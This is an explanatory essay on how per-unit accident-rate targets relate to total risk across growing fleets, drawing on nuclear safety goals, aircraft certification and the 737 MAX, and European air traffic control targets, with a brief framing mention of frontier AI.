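# Per-unit risk targets and total risk budgets, from aircraft and reactors to frontier AI

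## Rates per unit and totals for a fleet

A safety target is a limit on how often a hazardous system may have an accident. Regulators usually set these limits per unit, such as a reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), a flight hour, an industrial site or a rocket launch. Even if every unit meets its target, the expected number of accidents rises as the number of units grows. Aviation authorities, nuclear regulators and planners of chemical sites have all faced this problem as their industries grew. It also applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because several developers each release many models.

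The arithmetic is short. Take a fleet (all the units of one kind in a country or the world) of 100 units. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a serious accident, and all of them run for 20 years. Then

expected number of accidents = rate × units × years

where the rate is the accident frequency of one unit per year, units is how many are operating, and years is the length of the period. The answer is 0.2. Over many such 20-year periods, there would be one accident for every five periods. The chance of at least one accident is

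chance of at least one = 1 − exp(−rate × units × years)

Here exp(−x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −x. If accidents occur independently and x of them happen on average, the chance of no accidents is exp(−x) and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−x). For the 100 units, the chance of at least one accident is 18%.

If the industry builds another 900 units, each exactly as safe as the first hundred, the expected number of accidents over 20 years is 2, and the chance of at least one is 86%. Total risk grows even though no operator has become careless and every unit still meets its target.

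### Working backwards from a total

The first formula also gives the rate each unit must achieve, which is the expected number that society will tolerate divided by (units × years). If that number stays fixed and the fleet doubles, the rate has to halve.

| Units | Expected accidents in 20 years at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of at least one | Rate that keeps the expected number at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
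| 100 | 0.2 | 18% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 33% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 400 | 0.8 | 55% | 1 in 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 86% | 1 in 100,000 |

A fleet that doubles every ten years therefore needs a rate that falls by nearly 7% a year just to stand still.

MIT's *The Future of Nuclear Power* (2003), a study of whether reactors could help limit carbon emissions, considered a threefold expansion of the world's reactor capacity by 2050. The team started from the core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage a reactor's core. Experts put it at about 1 in 10,000 for American plants, using probabilistic risk assessment, which traces sequences of failures and adds up their likelihoods. At that rate, the expansion would be expected to cause four core damage accidents between 2005 and 2055. The team wanted one or fewer, so it called for a rate of 1 in 100,000.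 This target came from a limit on total risk, which Physics Today's *MIT study sees nuclear power as green weapon against global warming* quotes as less than one serious release in 50 years "from all fuel cycle activity".

A fourfold cut in the accident rate would reduce the expected number of accidents from four to one, so a tenfold cut leaves some margin. That margin seems sensible because the starting rate was uncertain. By the end of 2002, American reactors had run for 2,679 reactor-years with one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979. One event is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but if the true rate matched that record, the same expansion would lead to roughly 15 accidents.

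Some per-unit targets began as totals. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2025 history, describes two such American proposals from the early 1980s. In one, the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to occur about once in several decades across the whole expected population of reactors. It converted this into a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The limit matches the original aim only for a particular fleet size. At that rate, 300 reactors would have an accident every 33 years on average, and 1,000 would have one every decade.

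The other proposal came from engineers at General Atomic, a reactor company. They sorted accidents by the chance that each would ever happen in the American nuclear programme. An accident with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year had about an even chance of happening, one at 1 in 100,000 was 90% certain not to happen, and one at 1 in a million was 99% certain not to. By the second formula, these figures imply a programme of roughly 7,000 to 10,000 reactor-years. If the engineers had expected a programme ten times larger, the 1 in 100,000 accident would have had about an even chance of happening, and every boundary in their scheme would have moved.

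### Individual and societal risk

Many targets limit the risk to an individual instead of the frequency of accidents, and such a target can be met for every person while the total risk rises. Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills a person at a given place. Societal risk is the risk of accidents that kill many people at once, which analysts usually state as a frequency for each number of deaths.

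*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains how inspectors estimate individual risk. They take a hypothetical person at a particular spot, work out how likely each kind of plant failure is, how much poison or radioactivity would reach that spot in different weather, and what it would do to them, and then add up the results. The number of neighbours does not affect the result. *Risk metrics*, teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the expected deaths per year in a group as the number of people times the individual risk. A plant that imposes a 1 in a million yearly risk of death on each of 1,000 neighbours kills one person per thousand years on average. With a million neighbours at the same individual risk, it kills one per year on average.

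Adding plants has a similar effect. A second plant on the other side of the country does not change the individual risk to people near the first. HSE proposed that no large industrial plant should impose a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year on any member of the public, with a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations. It suggested that society should tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a major accident with many deaths. Suppose each plant has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills several hundred people. No neighbour's risk from such accidents can exceed 1 in 100,000, so the individual benchmark is met. A hundred such plants together reach the societal limit, and two hundred reach twice that limit, although nobody's individual risk has changed.

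An accident that kills 1,000 people once in 100,000 years and one that kills ten people once in 1,000 years both cause one expected death per century. But HSE observed that people take a single disaster more seriously than the same number of scattered deaths, partly because a disaster also brings disruption, fear and questions about who was responsible. Criteria for societal risk therefore consider the number killed at once as well as the average. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a Dutch university textbook, links individual limits to fairness in how harm falls on people, and societal limits to the total effect.

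A limit on individual risk is easily mistaken for a limit on societal risk. In 1983 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set an objective of limiting the risk of cancer death in "the population" around a plant to 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. According to the NRC history, its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out in 1985 that this is an individual limit, because it does not depend on how many people an accident would affect. *Development of an Updated Societal-Risk Goal for Nuclear Power Safety*, by Bier, Corradini and colleagues, goes further and argues that American policy has never had a true societal-risk goal. It adds that real nuclear accidents have caused serious social disruption even where few people died, which a limit on deaths does not address.

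### Where simple addition goes wrong

The formulas above assume that units are identical, independent and unchanging. Real fleets violate all three assumptions, which makes the formulas overestimate risk in some cases and underestimate it in others.

The 18% chance of at least one accident among the 100 units over 20 years assumes that they fail independently. But a single cause, such as an earthquake or a design fault repeated in every copy, can make several units fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. In the extreme case, all the danger comes from one shared fault that strikes on average once in 10,000 years and causes an accident in every unit. The expected number of accidents over 20 years is still 0.2, because expected numbers add up whether or not the events are independent. But the chance of any accident falls from 18% to 0.2%, and if the fault strikes, all 100 accidents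 happen at once. Whether that is better or worse depends on whether society could cope with 100 accidents in the same week, which the expected number doesn't measure.

In *The Use of Individual and Societal Risk Criteria*, Jonkman, Jongejan and Maaskant (2011) estimated societal risk for the whole of the Netherlands, where low-lying land is divided into "dike rings", areas that each have their own closed line of flood defences. They found that a single flood event can overwhelm several rings at once, which significantly affects national societal risk. Someone who treated the rings as independent could get the average yearly deaths right and still badly underestimate how often a flood would kill a very large number of people.

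Common causes of failure can also spoil the estimate for a single unit. In a simplified example from HSE, a reactor's main feedwater pumps fail once in 100 years and its shutdown system fails once in 100,000 demands. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in 10 million chance per year that both fail, but only if nothing that stops the pumps also affects the shutdown system. Engineers add back-up equipment to guard against random breakdowns, but identical back-ups share their design faults, so inspectors may insist on dissimilar ones, such as one pump with an electric drive and another with a steam turbine. Using dissimilar designs works less well for complicated systems. In software experiments, designers who worked independently on the same problem sometimes made similar mistakes.

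Units also differ in safety. In principle, this can be handled by adding up each unit's own rate instead of multiplying one rate by the number of units. Suppose 90 units have a rate of 1 in 100,000 and ten old ones have a rate of 1 in 1,000. The ten old units would produce over 90% of the expected accidents. A regulator worried about the total would reduce it much more by fixing or closing those ten than by refusing permission for ten new ones. This is a serious objection to crude limits on the number of units. British regulators did treat new and old plants differently, applying the stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 only to new stations.

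Finally, the rate per unit can change as the fleet grows. The MIT team credited the better performance of reactors to independent peer review and to operators learning about each other's mishaps, so a larger fleet may itself help to lower the rate. If the rate halves while the fleet doubles, the yearly total stays the same. But nothing guarantees this. In 2002 an inspection at Davis-Besse, an American plant, found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, after the owners had failed to respond to earlier signs. The MIT team considered it an open question whether the average plant had an effective safety culture.

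### One limit for each unit, or one for all of them

In 1988, in the first edition of its document, HSE concluded that one considerable accident per 10,000 years from a whole programme of modern British reactors would be just tolerable. This was a risk budget, a fixed limit on total risk that the sources of the risk share. With equal shares, each of 20 reactors would have to achieve 1 in 200,000 a year, and each of 50 reactors 1 in 500,000. By 1992 HSE still held that "there clearly is some maximum" number of reactors the country could tolerate, but it now applied the limit to each plant. It did so because nobody knew the risks of future designs, decisions on new stations would be made one at a time on proposals from competing utilities, and whether a total was tolerable depended on the benefit society assigned to nuclear power and the costs of alternatives such as fossil fuel. These are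 good practical reasons, but none of them shows that the total is unimportant.

Assigning responsibility is probably the biggest practical difficulty with a total risk budget. British law places the duty of safety on whoever controls the work, so an inspector can hold one operator to a per-unit target and take away its licence. But no single operator controls the total, so if the fifty-first reactor takes the country over the limit, it is not obvious whether the fault lies with the company that built it, whose plant may be the safest of all, or with the owner of the oldest one. Someone would need the power to set and enforce an allocation, the rule for dividing the budget among the sources.

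There is also an argument in principle for per-unit limits, that benefits grow with the number of units. Several early American proposals reflected this by scaling permitted deaths to the electricity generated. According to the NRC history, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed in 1980 a goal of fewer than two delayed cancer deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt hours from a nuclear plant, with an absolute ceiling of ten. The committee compared this with an estimated 10 to 200 deaths from the pollution of a coal plant producing the same electricity. Such a rule deliberately permits more deaths as reactors are added. If each new reactor replaces a coal plant, a cap on reactors would reduce nuclear deaths but increase deaths overall. The argument is strong as long as the new units replace something worse. It is much weaker when they only add to what people already use, because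 the extra benefit alone must then justify the extra deaths.

It also assumes that an accident at one unit does not reduce the benefits of the others, which is doubtful in the nuclear industry. MIT warned that a serious accident could lead to shutdowns of operating plants and moratoria on new ones. The NRC had made a similar point in its 1986 policy statement. According to the NRC history, the aim was to be reasonably sure that no American reactor would ever suffer severe core damage. This aim covers the whole fleet, but the NRC set no fleet-wide number for it.

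Suppose that any accident leads governments to close the entire fleet for a year, and that each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident in any given year. With 100 reactors in the fleet, an owner should expect to lose about 1% of output to these closures. With 1,000 reactors, the owner should expect to lose about 10%, almost all of it because of accidents at other companies' plants.

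## Aircraft certification: a failure rate per flight hour and the crashes expected across a fleet

Aircraft engineers often describe the safety target for airliners as "one in a billion". To get a new design approved, a manufacturer has to show that each system failure able to destroy the aircraft would happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The American requirement is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness rules, and Europe has a matching one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, gives its current guidance on complying with the American rule in *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

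### Where one in a billion comes from

The number dates from Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. According to the FAA, British regulators started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours. They estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of these accidents, and concluded that all the systems on a new aircraft should together cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

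That was a risk budget for one aircraft. To check it directly, an engineer would have to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the regulators found onerous and somewhat impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the budget. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, and it may have many possible causes. In one line, the derivation is

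1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

where the first number is the rate of severe accidents per flight hour, the tenth is the share due to systems, and 100 is the assumed number of failure conditions. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, gives the same reasoning for the European rule, and describes the figure of 100 as an arbitrary assumption.

*Understanding Aircraft System Safety Assessments*, an article in the helicopter magazine *Vertical*, starts from a different rate, about four accidents per million hours worldwide in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per 10 million hours, but regulators chose one per 10 million because they wanted safety to improve. On this account the target required systems to become four times safer, rather than only holding them to their existing share of accidents, as in the FAA's account.

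One in a billion applies only to the worst failures. The FAA sets a looser limit for less serious ones.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest permitted chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
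| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Meeting the number is not enough to get a design approved. Except in a few extreme cases, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated chance below one in a billion is not enough to rule it out. But the FAA tolerates some imprecision and may accept a result up to three times the limit.

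As with a reactor's pumps and shutdown system, engineers can multiply the failure rates of two aircraft systems only if no single cause can disable both. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to look for common causes such as fire, leaking fluid, a burst tyre, lightning or the same maintenance error on both systems.

### Fleet size in the definition and in the number

The FAA requires a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which means that engineers do not expect it during the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. This definition takes account of fleet size, but the numerical limit is the same however many aircraft there are.

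Suppose a type has 1,000 aircraft, each of which flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, a total of 75 million hours. A failure condition at the limit would cause 0.075 crashes on average, so it is reasonable not to expect one. But 100 such conditions would cause 7.5 crashes on average. If the manufacturer sells 5,000 aircraft instead, the average for a single condition rises to 0.375, which means a 31% chance of at least one crash. It is hard to call a crash with that probability extremely improbable, even though the rate per flight hour is the same.

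Real aircraft should do better than this, because many failure conditions have probabilities far below the limit. Still, a very successful type could meet the numerical limit without meeting the verbal standard. The FAA acknowledges a related gap. It wants catastrophic failures to be so rare that none is expected on any airliner the rule covers, but it approves one type at a time, so in practice each manufacturer considers only its own type.

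The derivation does not account for traffic growth. If systems caused severe accidents at the full budgeted rate of one per 10 million flight hours, airliners would have about ten such accidents a year at 100 million annual flight hours, the order of magnitude of today's traffic.

The regulators did worry about growth in the number of critical systems on each aircraft. When the FAA first published these probabilities, in 1982, its main aim was to stop that growth from making a catastrophe more likely. The FAA says the values are not goals for the accident rate, and that it has kept them since Concorde because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable. This is a reasonable defence of the values as a design tool, but it means that something else has to control the total risk across the fleet.

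### Lundberg's falling target

Bo Lundberg, the head of Sweden's aeronautical research institute, argued in detail for tying the accident rate to traffic in his 1962 lecture *Speed and Safety in Civil Aviation*. By his figures, airlines in the member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, had about three fatal accidents per million flight hours, which is closer to Vertical's starting point than to the FAA's. The death rate had fallen steadily until about 1953 and then stayed at around 11 per billion passenger-miles.

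Lundberg accepted that this was safe enough for an individual passenger, who could fly around the world thousands of times before a fatal accident became likely. But he thought public confidence depended on the absolute number of crashes, because people react to how often they read about disasters. If the rate stayed the same while traffic grew, he projected that scheduled flights would kill around 30,000 people a year early in the twenty-first century. Including charter flights, he projected about 60,000 deaths a year by 2010, with three or four disasters reported in the headlines every day.

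Lundberg reasoned that if society would accept 400 deaths a year in scheduled flying, about half the existing number, the permitted death rate in any year was 400 divided by the traffic expected that year. He drew this as a continuously falling curve but considered it unattainable in practice, because aircraft stay in service for many years and the safety of the 1960s fleet depended largely on decisions made 10 to 15 years earlier. He instead proposed goals in steps of about 15 years, each announced well in advance.

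| Goal year | Forecast traffic (billion passenger-miles) | Permitted deaths per billion passenger-miles | Resulting deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 450 | 1 | 450 |
| 1995 | 1,200 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 480 to 720 |
| 2010 | 2,500 | 0.25 to 0.4 | 625 to 1,000 |

Even this plan would let the yearly total rise, and Lundberg left open whether the public would accept that. He estimated that the plan would lead to about 1,000 fatal accidents between 1965 and 2010, compared with 12,000 if the rate per passenger-mile did not improve.

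#### Dividing the total among causes

Lundberg wanted to turn the total into design requirements with a method called the Allotment of Probability Shares. Regulators would first agree on a maximum accident rate, such as one fatal accident per 2 million flight hours. They would reserve part of it for unforeseen causes, with a larger reserve for radically new aircraft, where there are more surprises. They would divide the rest between risks that engineers could limit by statistical methods and those they could not, such as many human errors.

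Lundberg would then split each group further, giving larger shares to risks that are hard to reduce and smaller shares to accidents that the public would find inexcusable, such as a wing breaking from metal fatigue in good weather. For all fatigue failures he suggested about one per billion flight hours, which on his forecast meant one such crash worldwide every 30 to 40 years. He wondered whether even this rate was low enough.

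A share is useful even when nobody can calculate the risk in advance. If collisions exceeded their share, for example, that would signal a need to tighten air traffic control. Lundberg argued that without shares, each risk might look extremely remote while an unknown number of them added up to an unacceptable total.

Like Lundberg's method, the British method for Concorde divides a total among causes. The British started from a past accident rate and kept the resulting limit, while Lundberg started from the number of deaths the public would tolerate and expected to tighten the rate as traffic grew. European air traffic control later adopted a target with a similar aim, and the Netherlands set a ceiling on total risk around Schiphol airport.

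#### One rate for every fleet

Lundberg thought manufacturers should treat each aircraft type as if it were the only one in the world, so a type with only 20 aircraft should not be less safe than a type with 2,000, even though so small a fleet would cause few crashes either way. If small fleets were allowed to be less safe, total crashes would rise with every new one, regulators would need to know how many aircraft a manufacturer would eventually sell, and a design would face stricter rules because it sold well.

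So fleet size should affect the common rate, but not how the rate varies between types. He made one exception, for large aircraft, because a crash that kills several hundred people does more damage to public confidence. If aircraft were divided into two classes, he wanted the limit for large aircraft to be at least five times stricter.

Lundberg also saw that flight experience could not show whether a new type met such a target. If a type had one accident per 300,000 hours, he thought engineers would need about 1.5 million hours of flying to estimate the rate, or about five years with a fleet of 100 aircraft. For the target of one accident per 2 million hours, the same fleet would need more than 30 years. A regulator relying on the accident record would therefore learn that a type was too dangerous only after many deaths.

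### The American goal of 1997

American policymakers reached a similar conclusion from traffic forecasts 35 years later. After TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in July 1996, President Clinton set up a commission on aviation safety and security under Vice President Al Gore. Its February 1997 report cited a Boeing forecast that an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015 unless the accident rate fell. The commission recommended cutting the American fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years.

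Cutting the rate by 80% in ten years requires it to fall by about 15% a year. If the number of flights grew by 40% over the decade, the number of fatal accidents per year would still fall by 72%. The commission set its goal as a rate, but made it strict enough that the number of fatal accidents would fall under any likely growth in traffic.

The fatal accident rate fell by about 65% by 2007, a large improvement but short of the goal. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of regulators and companies that formed to pursue the goal, reported an 83% cut by 2008 in a different measure, fatality risk, which gives more weight to accidents that kill most of the people on board. From February 2009 until January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airline killed more than one person.

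The team's method was close to what Lundberg called accumulated experience. Its members studied past accidents, looked for common causes, and agreed on equipment, training and procedures to remove them. Lundberg had doubted this approach could do more than keep the rate constant. The American results suggest he was too pessimistic, at least where regulators and airlines could also learn from flights that nearly went wrong.

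### Fleet risk after an aircraft enters service

The FAA does multiply by the number of aircraft once it finds a fault in an existing fleet. Its draft *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, which would replace a 2011 version, describes the method. MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025) reported that the agency invited comments on the draft in March 2025. MARPA, a trade association for makers of replacement parts, expected the draft to influence how the FAA assesses risk in other projects too.

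An engineer who uses TARAM calculates two kinds of risk. For a fault that occurs at a constant rate, fleet risk is

expected deaths = F × U × T × N × CP × FIR × EO

where F is how often the fault occurs per flight hour, U is the number of hours each aircraft flies per day, T is the number of days, and N is the number of aircraft. CP is the chance that the fault leads to a dangerous outcome such as a crash, FIR is the fraction of the people exposed who die in that outcome, and EO is the number of people exposed. Individual risk is the chance that a person on board dies per flight hour:

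individual risk = F × CP × FIR

Suppose a fault occurs once per million flight hours, one in 20 occurrences leads to a crash, a crash kills 80% of those on board, and each aircraft carries 150 people. Each person on board then has a 1 in 25 million risk of death per flight hour. If 500 aircraft each fly eight hours a day, the expected number of deaths is 0.024 a day, or about 175 over 20 years. Doubling the fleet to 1,000 aircraft doubles the expected deaths to about 350, while the individual risk per flight hour stays the same.

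If the FAA decides to require a correction, the aircraft usually keep flying while airlines carry it out, and the FAA uses fleet risk to decide how much time is acceptable. The draft handbook's guideline is at most three expected deaths during the correction period for aircraft with 150 or more people exposed. In the example, the 500 aircraft would reach this limit after 125 days and the 1,000 aircraft after 62 days.

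For smaller aircraft, the FAA leaves EO out of the formula and sets a limit of 0.02 "weighted events", where an event that kills everyone exposed counts as one. With 150 people on board, this equals 3 expected deaths (0.02 × 150), the same as the limit for larger aircraft. With 50 people on board, it equals one expected death, so the FAA allows fewer total expected deaths for small aircraft.

The method also covers faults that only make an accident worse. If an emergency exit jams, engineers count only the extra deaths it would cause in an evacuation, which is the fault's marginal risk. For defects that develop with wear, such as cracks in metal parts, they estimate how many aircraft will be affected and the chance that nobody detects the defect in time.

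TARAM therefore limits the deaths expected across a fleet from one fault, whereas certification sets no such limit for the aircraft as a whole. But the limit applies to each fault separately, so if the FAA is correcting ten faults at once and each reaches its limit, the expected total is 30 deaths. The formula does not include the other faults on the aircraft, or crashes from other causes.

The results also depend heavily on judgement. The FAA tells engineers to use their best estimates and to avoid deliberately cautious ones, since inflated risks could divert resources from more serious problems. It recommends varying uncertain inputs, especially those that involve human reliability. The US National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that in practice FAA decisions considered only single best estimates of risk, sometimes with a check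 that varied one input at a time, and that the agency had just one recognised TARAM expert.

### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor gave false readings of the angle at which the wing met the air.

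When Boeing certified the aircraft, it rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The limit was therefore about one in 100,000 per flight hour instead of the one in a billion for catastrophic failures, and the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and the time pilots take to respond, and the FAA did so in its 2024 guidance.

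In December 2018, FAA engineers used TARAM to estimate what would happen if nobody corrected MCAS. They projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the 45-year service life of a fleet expected to reach about 4,800 aircraft, an average of one crash every three years. The engineers assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly to a malfunction. The FAA had already ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for this emergency, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A committee of the House of Representatives made the analysis public a year later.

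The estimate of fifteen crashes implies a much smaller risk over a short correction period. It covers 4,800 aircraft over 45 years, which works out to one crash per 14,400 aircraft-years. Only about 350 aircraft were flying in December 2018, so at that rate they would average one crash every 41 years. If each crash killed 189 people, the fleet would reach the draft handbook's limit of three expected deaths after about eight months, or somewhat sooner with new deliveries. A few more months of flying was therefore consistent with the method, provided the estimate was right.

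On 10 March 2019, 14 weeks after the analysis, a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. The FAA's estimate implied about a 0.6% chance of a crash in those 14 weeks. It is much more likely that the estimate was far too low than that the agency was extremely unlucky.

The assumption about crews seems the most likely error. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same malfunction on the same aircraft and recovered, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. When the engineers made their estimate, one of the two crews known to have faced the problem had crashed. They had some reason to expect better results after pilots received the new instructions, but two cases were too few to support a failure rate of one in 100. If they had assumed that half of all crews would fail, the expected deaths would have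 been 50 times higher, and the fleet would have reached the three-death limit in about five days instead of eight months.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after many other countries had done so, and allowed it to fly again in November 2020. The National Academies noted that only the FAA's Administrator can ground an airliner, and that engineers have no specific threshold for recommending it. Officials can therefore know from the fleet risk that a fault will cause many deaths over several decades and still not know whether to stop flights this week. For that decision they need a reliable estimate of the risk over the next few weeks, but the 737 MAX estimates were most uncertain for that period.

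### Accident rates against traffic

Over the long run, the world's airlines have reduced the rate of fatal accidents faster than traffic has grown. In 2010, passengers on scheduled flights travelled nearly 3 trillion miles, somewhat more than Lundberg had forecast, and about 700 people died. That is about 0.24 deaths per billion passenger-miles, slightly better than the strictest goal he had proposed for that year. The death toll was within the range he had expected and about 100 below the annual toll of the early 1960s, when traffic was many times smaller.

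The improvement continued after 2010. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, counted an average of one accident, fatal or not, per 456,000 flights in 2011–2015 and one per 810,000 flights in 2020–2024. In 2024 IATA counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, with 244 deaths on board.

Better engines, warning systems that alert pilots to nearby terrain or other aircraft, simulator training and the study of past accidents all helped lower the crash rate and the total number of crashes. Neither decline followed from the certification target, which has not changed since Concorde. If these improvements stopped, crashes would increase with traffic.

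Such a change would also take years to notice. ICAO, which counts accidents somewhat differently from IATA, recorded 72 deaths in 2023 and 296 in 2024. In 2025, two accidents, a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington and the crash of an Air India flight in Ahmedabad, killed 327 people. When there are about ten or fewer fatal accidents a year, one crash of a large aircraft can double the year's deaths, so a bad year is weak evidence that the underlying rate has risen.

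## European air traffic control: a target set to keep accidents constant as traffic grew

Lundberg wanted aviation authorities to set a tolerable number of accidents a year and divide it by the expected traffic. Around 2000, European governments did this for air traffic management (ATM), the work of keeping aircraft apart and organising the flow of traffic. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), a group of about 40 states, had drawn up the ATM 2000+ strategy, which Flight Safety Foundation (1998) described as a series of objectives for 2005, 2010 and 2015. One aim was that the number of accidents caused by ATM should not rise as traffic grew.

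EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic, set a numerical target to keep the number of accidents constant as traffic grew. Its *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), usually known as ESARR 4, allows air traffic management (ATM) to contribute directly to at most 1.55 accidents of commercial aircraft per 100 million flight hours (1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per hour), or 2.31 per 100 million flights. In aviation, such a maximum tolerable accident rate is called a target level of safety. A contribution is direct if the accident would not have happened without the ATM event, such as a controller clearing two aircraft onto the same runway.

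### From a yearly total to a rate per hour

EUROCONTROL's Safety Regulation Commission derived the number in a 2001 paper, SRC Policy Document 1. EUROCONTROL's *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* (2004) gives the same steps for governments that want a national figure:

permitted rate = accidents per year × share due to ATM ÷ flight hours expected in 2015

The permitted rate was calculated by dividing a past number of accidents by forecast traffic. The number of accidents per year came from the record for 1988 to 1999, and the share due to ATM was 2%. If ATM met the permitted rate and traffic matched the forecast, Europe would have as many ATM accidents in 2015 as in an average year of the 1990s. The British limit for Concorde, by contrast, was based on a past rate.

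EUROCONTROL's *Explanatory Material on ESARR 4 Requirements* (2005) explains why the commission set a rate instead of simply publishing the yearly total. Traffic changes from year to year, which made an absolute target hard to interpret. Manufacturers can also design equipment to meet a rate without analysing the whole ATM system. The commission worried that people would forget the assumptions behind the number and use it for other purposes, so it recorded those assumptions and planned to test them periodically. But it did not want to revise the target so often that designers had to keep adjusting to new values.

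The most important assumption is traffic growth. The 2004 guide offers three scenarios for states without their own forecast. The table applies each to the 16 years from 1999 to 2015.

| Traffic growth per year | Traffic in 2015 compared with 1999 | Permitted rate compared with 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.5 times | 67% |
| 3.6% | 1.8 times | 57% |
| 4.7% | 2.1 times | 48% |

EUROCONTROL suggested that states use the high-traffic scenario unless they had reason to choose another. This is the cautious choice, because the target is stricter than the policy needed if traffic grows less than forecast, but accidents increase if traffic grows more, even when everyone meets the target.

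At the target rate of 2.31 accidents per 100 million flights, the 15 million flights in 2015 would produce about 0.35 accidents a year, or one every three years. If that is 2% of the total, Europe had about 17 accidents a year from all causes. With 20 million flights, the figures are 0.46 and 23. These totals are plausible because the official definition of an accident includes serious injuries and damage that needs major repair, which means many accidents kill nobody.

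On these figures, ATM directly contributed to only four to six accidents from 1988 to 1999, so one more or one fewer would have moved the target by about a fifth. The commission knew that its data were thin. According to EUROCONTROL, incomplete records could make ATM look safer than it was and so lead to an excessively strict target. The commission therefore used professional judgement to set the maximum acceptable contribution of ATM, and checked that the judgement was credible against a 20-year record.

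The three digits in 1.55 are much more precise than the evidence behind them. *A different Historical Question* (Redmill, 2017) reproduces a message in which John Spriggs, an engineer at the British air traffic control company NATS, recalled where the figure came from. As he remembered it, analysts used an improvement factor to reduce the accident rate to 2.31 per 100 million flights, divided that by a conventional flight time of 90 minutes, and rounded the result up to 1.55. He had since seen a standard from another industry that divided 2.31 by 1.55 and concluded that the average flight lasts 89.4 minutes.

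### National targets

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, expects each state to set a target level of safety for its own air traffic services. Under EUROCONTROL's optional 2004 method, a state repeats the European calculation with its own accidents and traffic forecast. It may use its own figure instead of the European one only if it is lower.

Suppose two states have equal traffic, and one has 0.5 accidents per 100 million flight hours while the other has 2.6. Their average is the European target of 1.55. The more dangerous state must cut its rate by 40%, but the safer one may adopt the European figure and let its accidents triple. The European total still stays within the limit because neither state exceeds the European rate. However, EUROCONTROL noted that some governments understood the strategy to mean that accidents must not increase within their own country, which would prevent them from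 adopting a looser European figure. The strategy did not settle whether some countries could become less safe as long as Europe as a whole stayed within the limit.

Many states had no accidents from which to calculate a figure. EUROCONTROL told them to look for cases in ICAO's database and, if they found none, to adopt the European rate. A state that had accidents, but none due to ATM, could apply the European share of 2% or ask a group of experts to choose another.

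A country's accident record is weak evidence of whether it meets the European target. In 2003 French controllers handled about 2 million flight hours and Estonian controllers about 32,000. At exactly the target rate, France would have an ATM accident every 32 years on average and Estonia every 2,000 years. Even if Estonia's system were 20 times more dangerous than the target allows, the country should still expect to go 12 years without an ATM accident.

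Regulators therefore need to count less serious events, such as aircraft passing too close to each other. In 2001 the commission left the limits for four less severe classes of event in ESARR 4 blank because it did not have enough data. Brooker (2006), in *The European Single Sky Needs High Quality, Simple Incident Reporting*, found that the data were still poor five years later. He compared how often controllers in each state reported alerts from aircraft's on-board collision-avoidance equipment. In 2003 Belgium filed 42 reports for 108,000 flight hours and France 21 for 2 million, so Belgium's rate was 37 times as high. About half of the states supplied no reports at all. Brooker asked whether the states with few reports were really so much safer. It is much more likely that they reported a smaller share of their alerts.

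He recommended counting events that computers can detect, such as breaches of the minimum distance between aircraft, and relying less on expert panels to judge how dangerous each event was. That seems right, because controllers have a reason not to report incidents if their country's target depends on those reports and better reporting makes its record look worse.

### A second estimate

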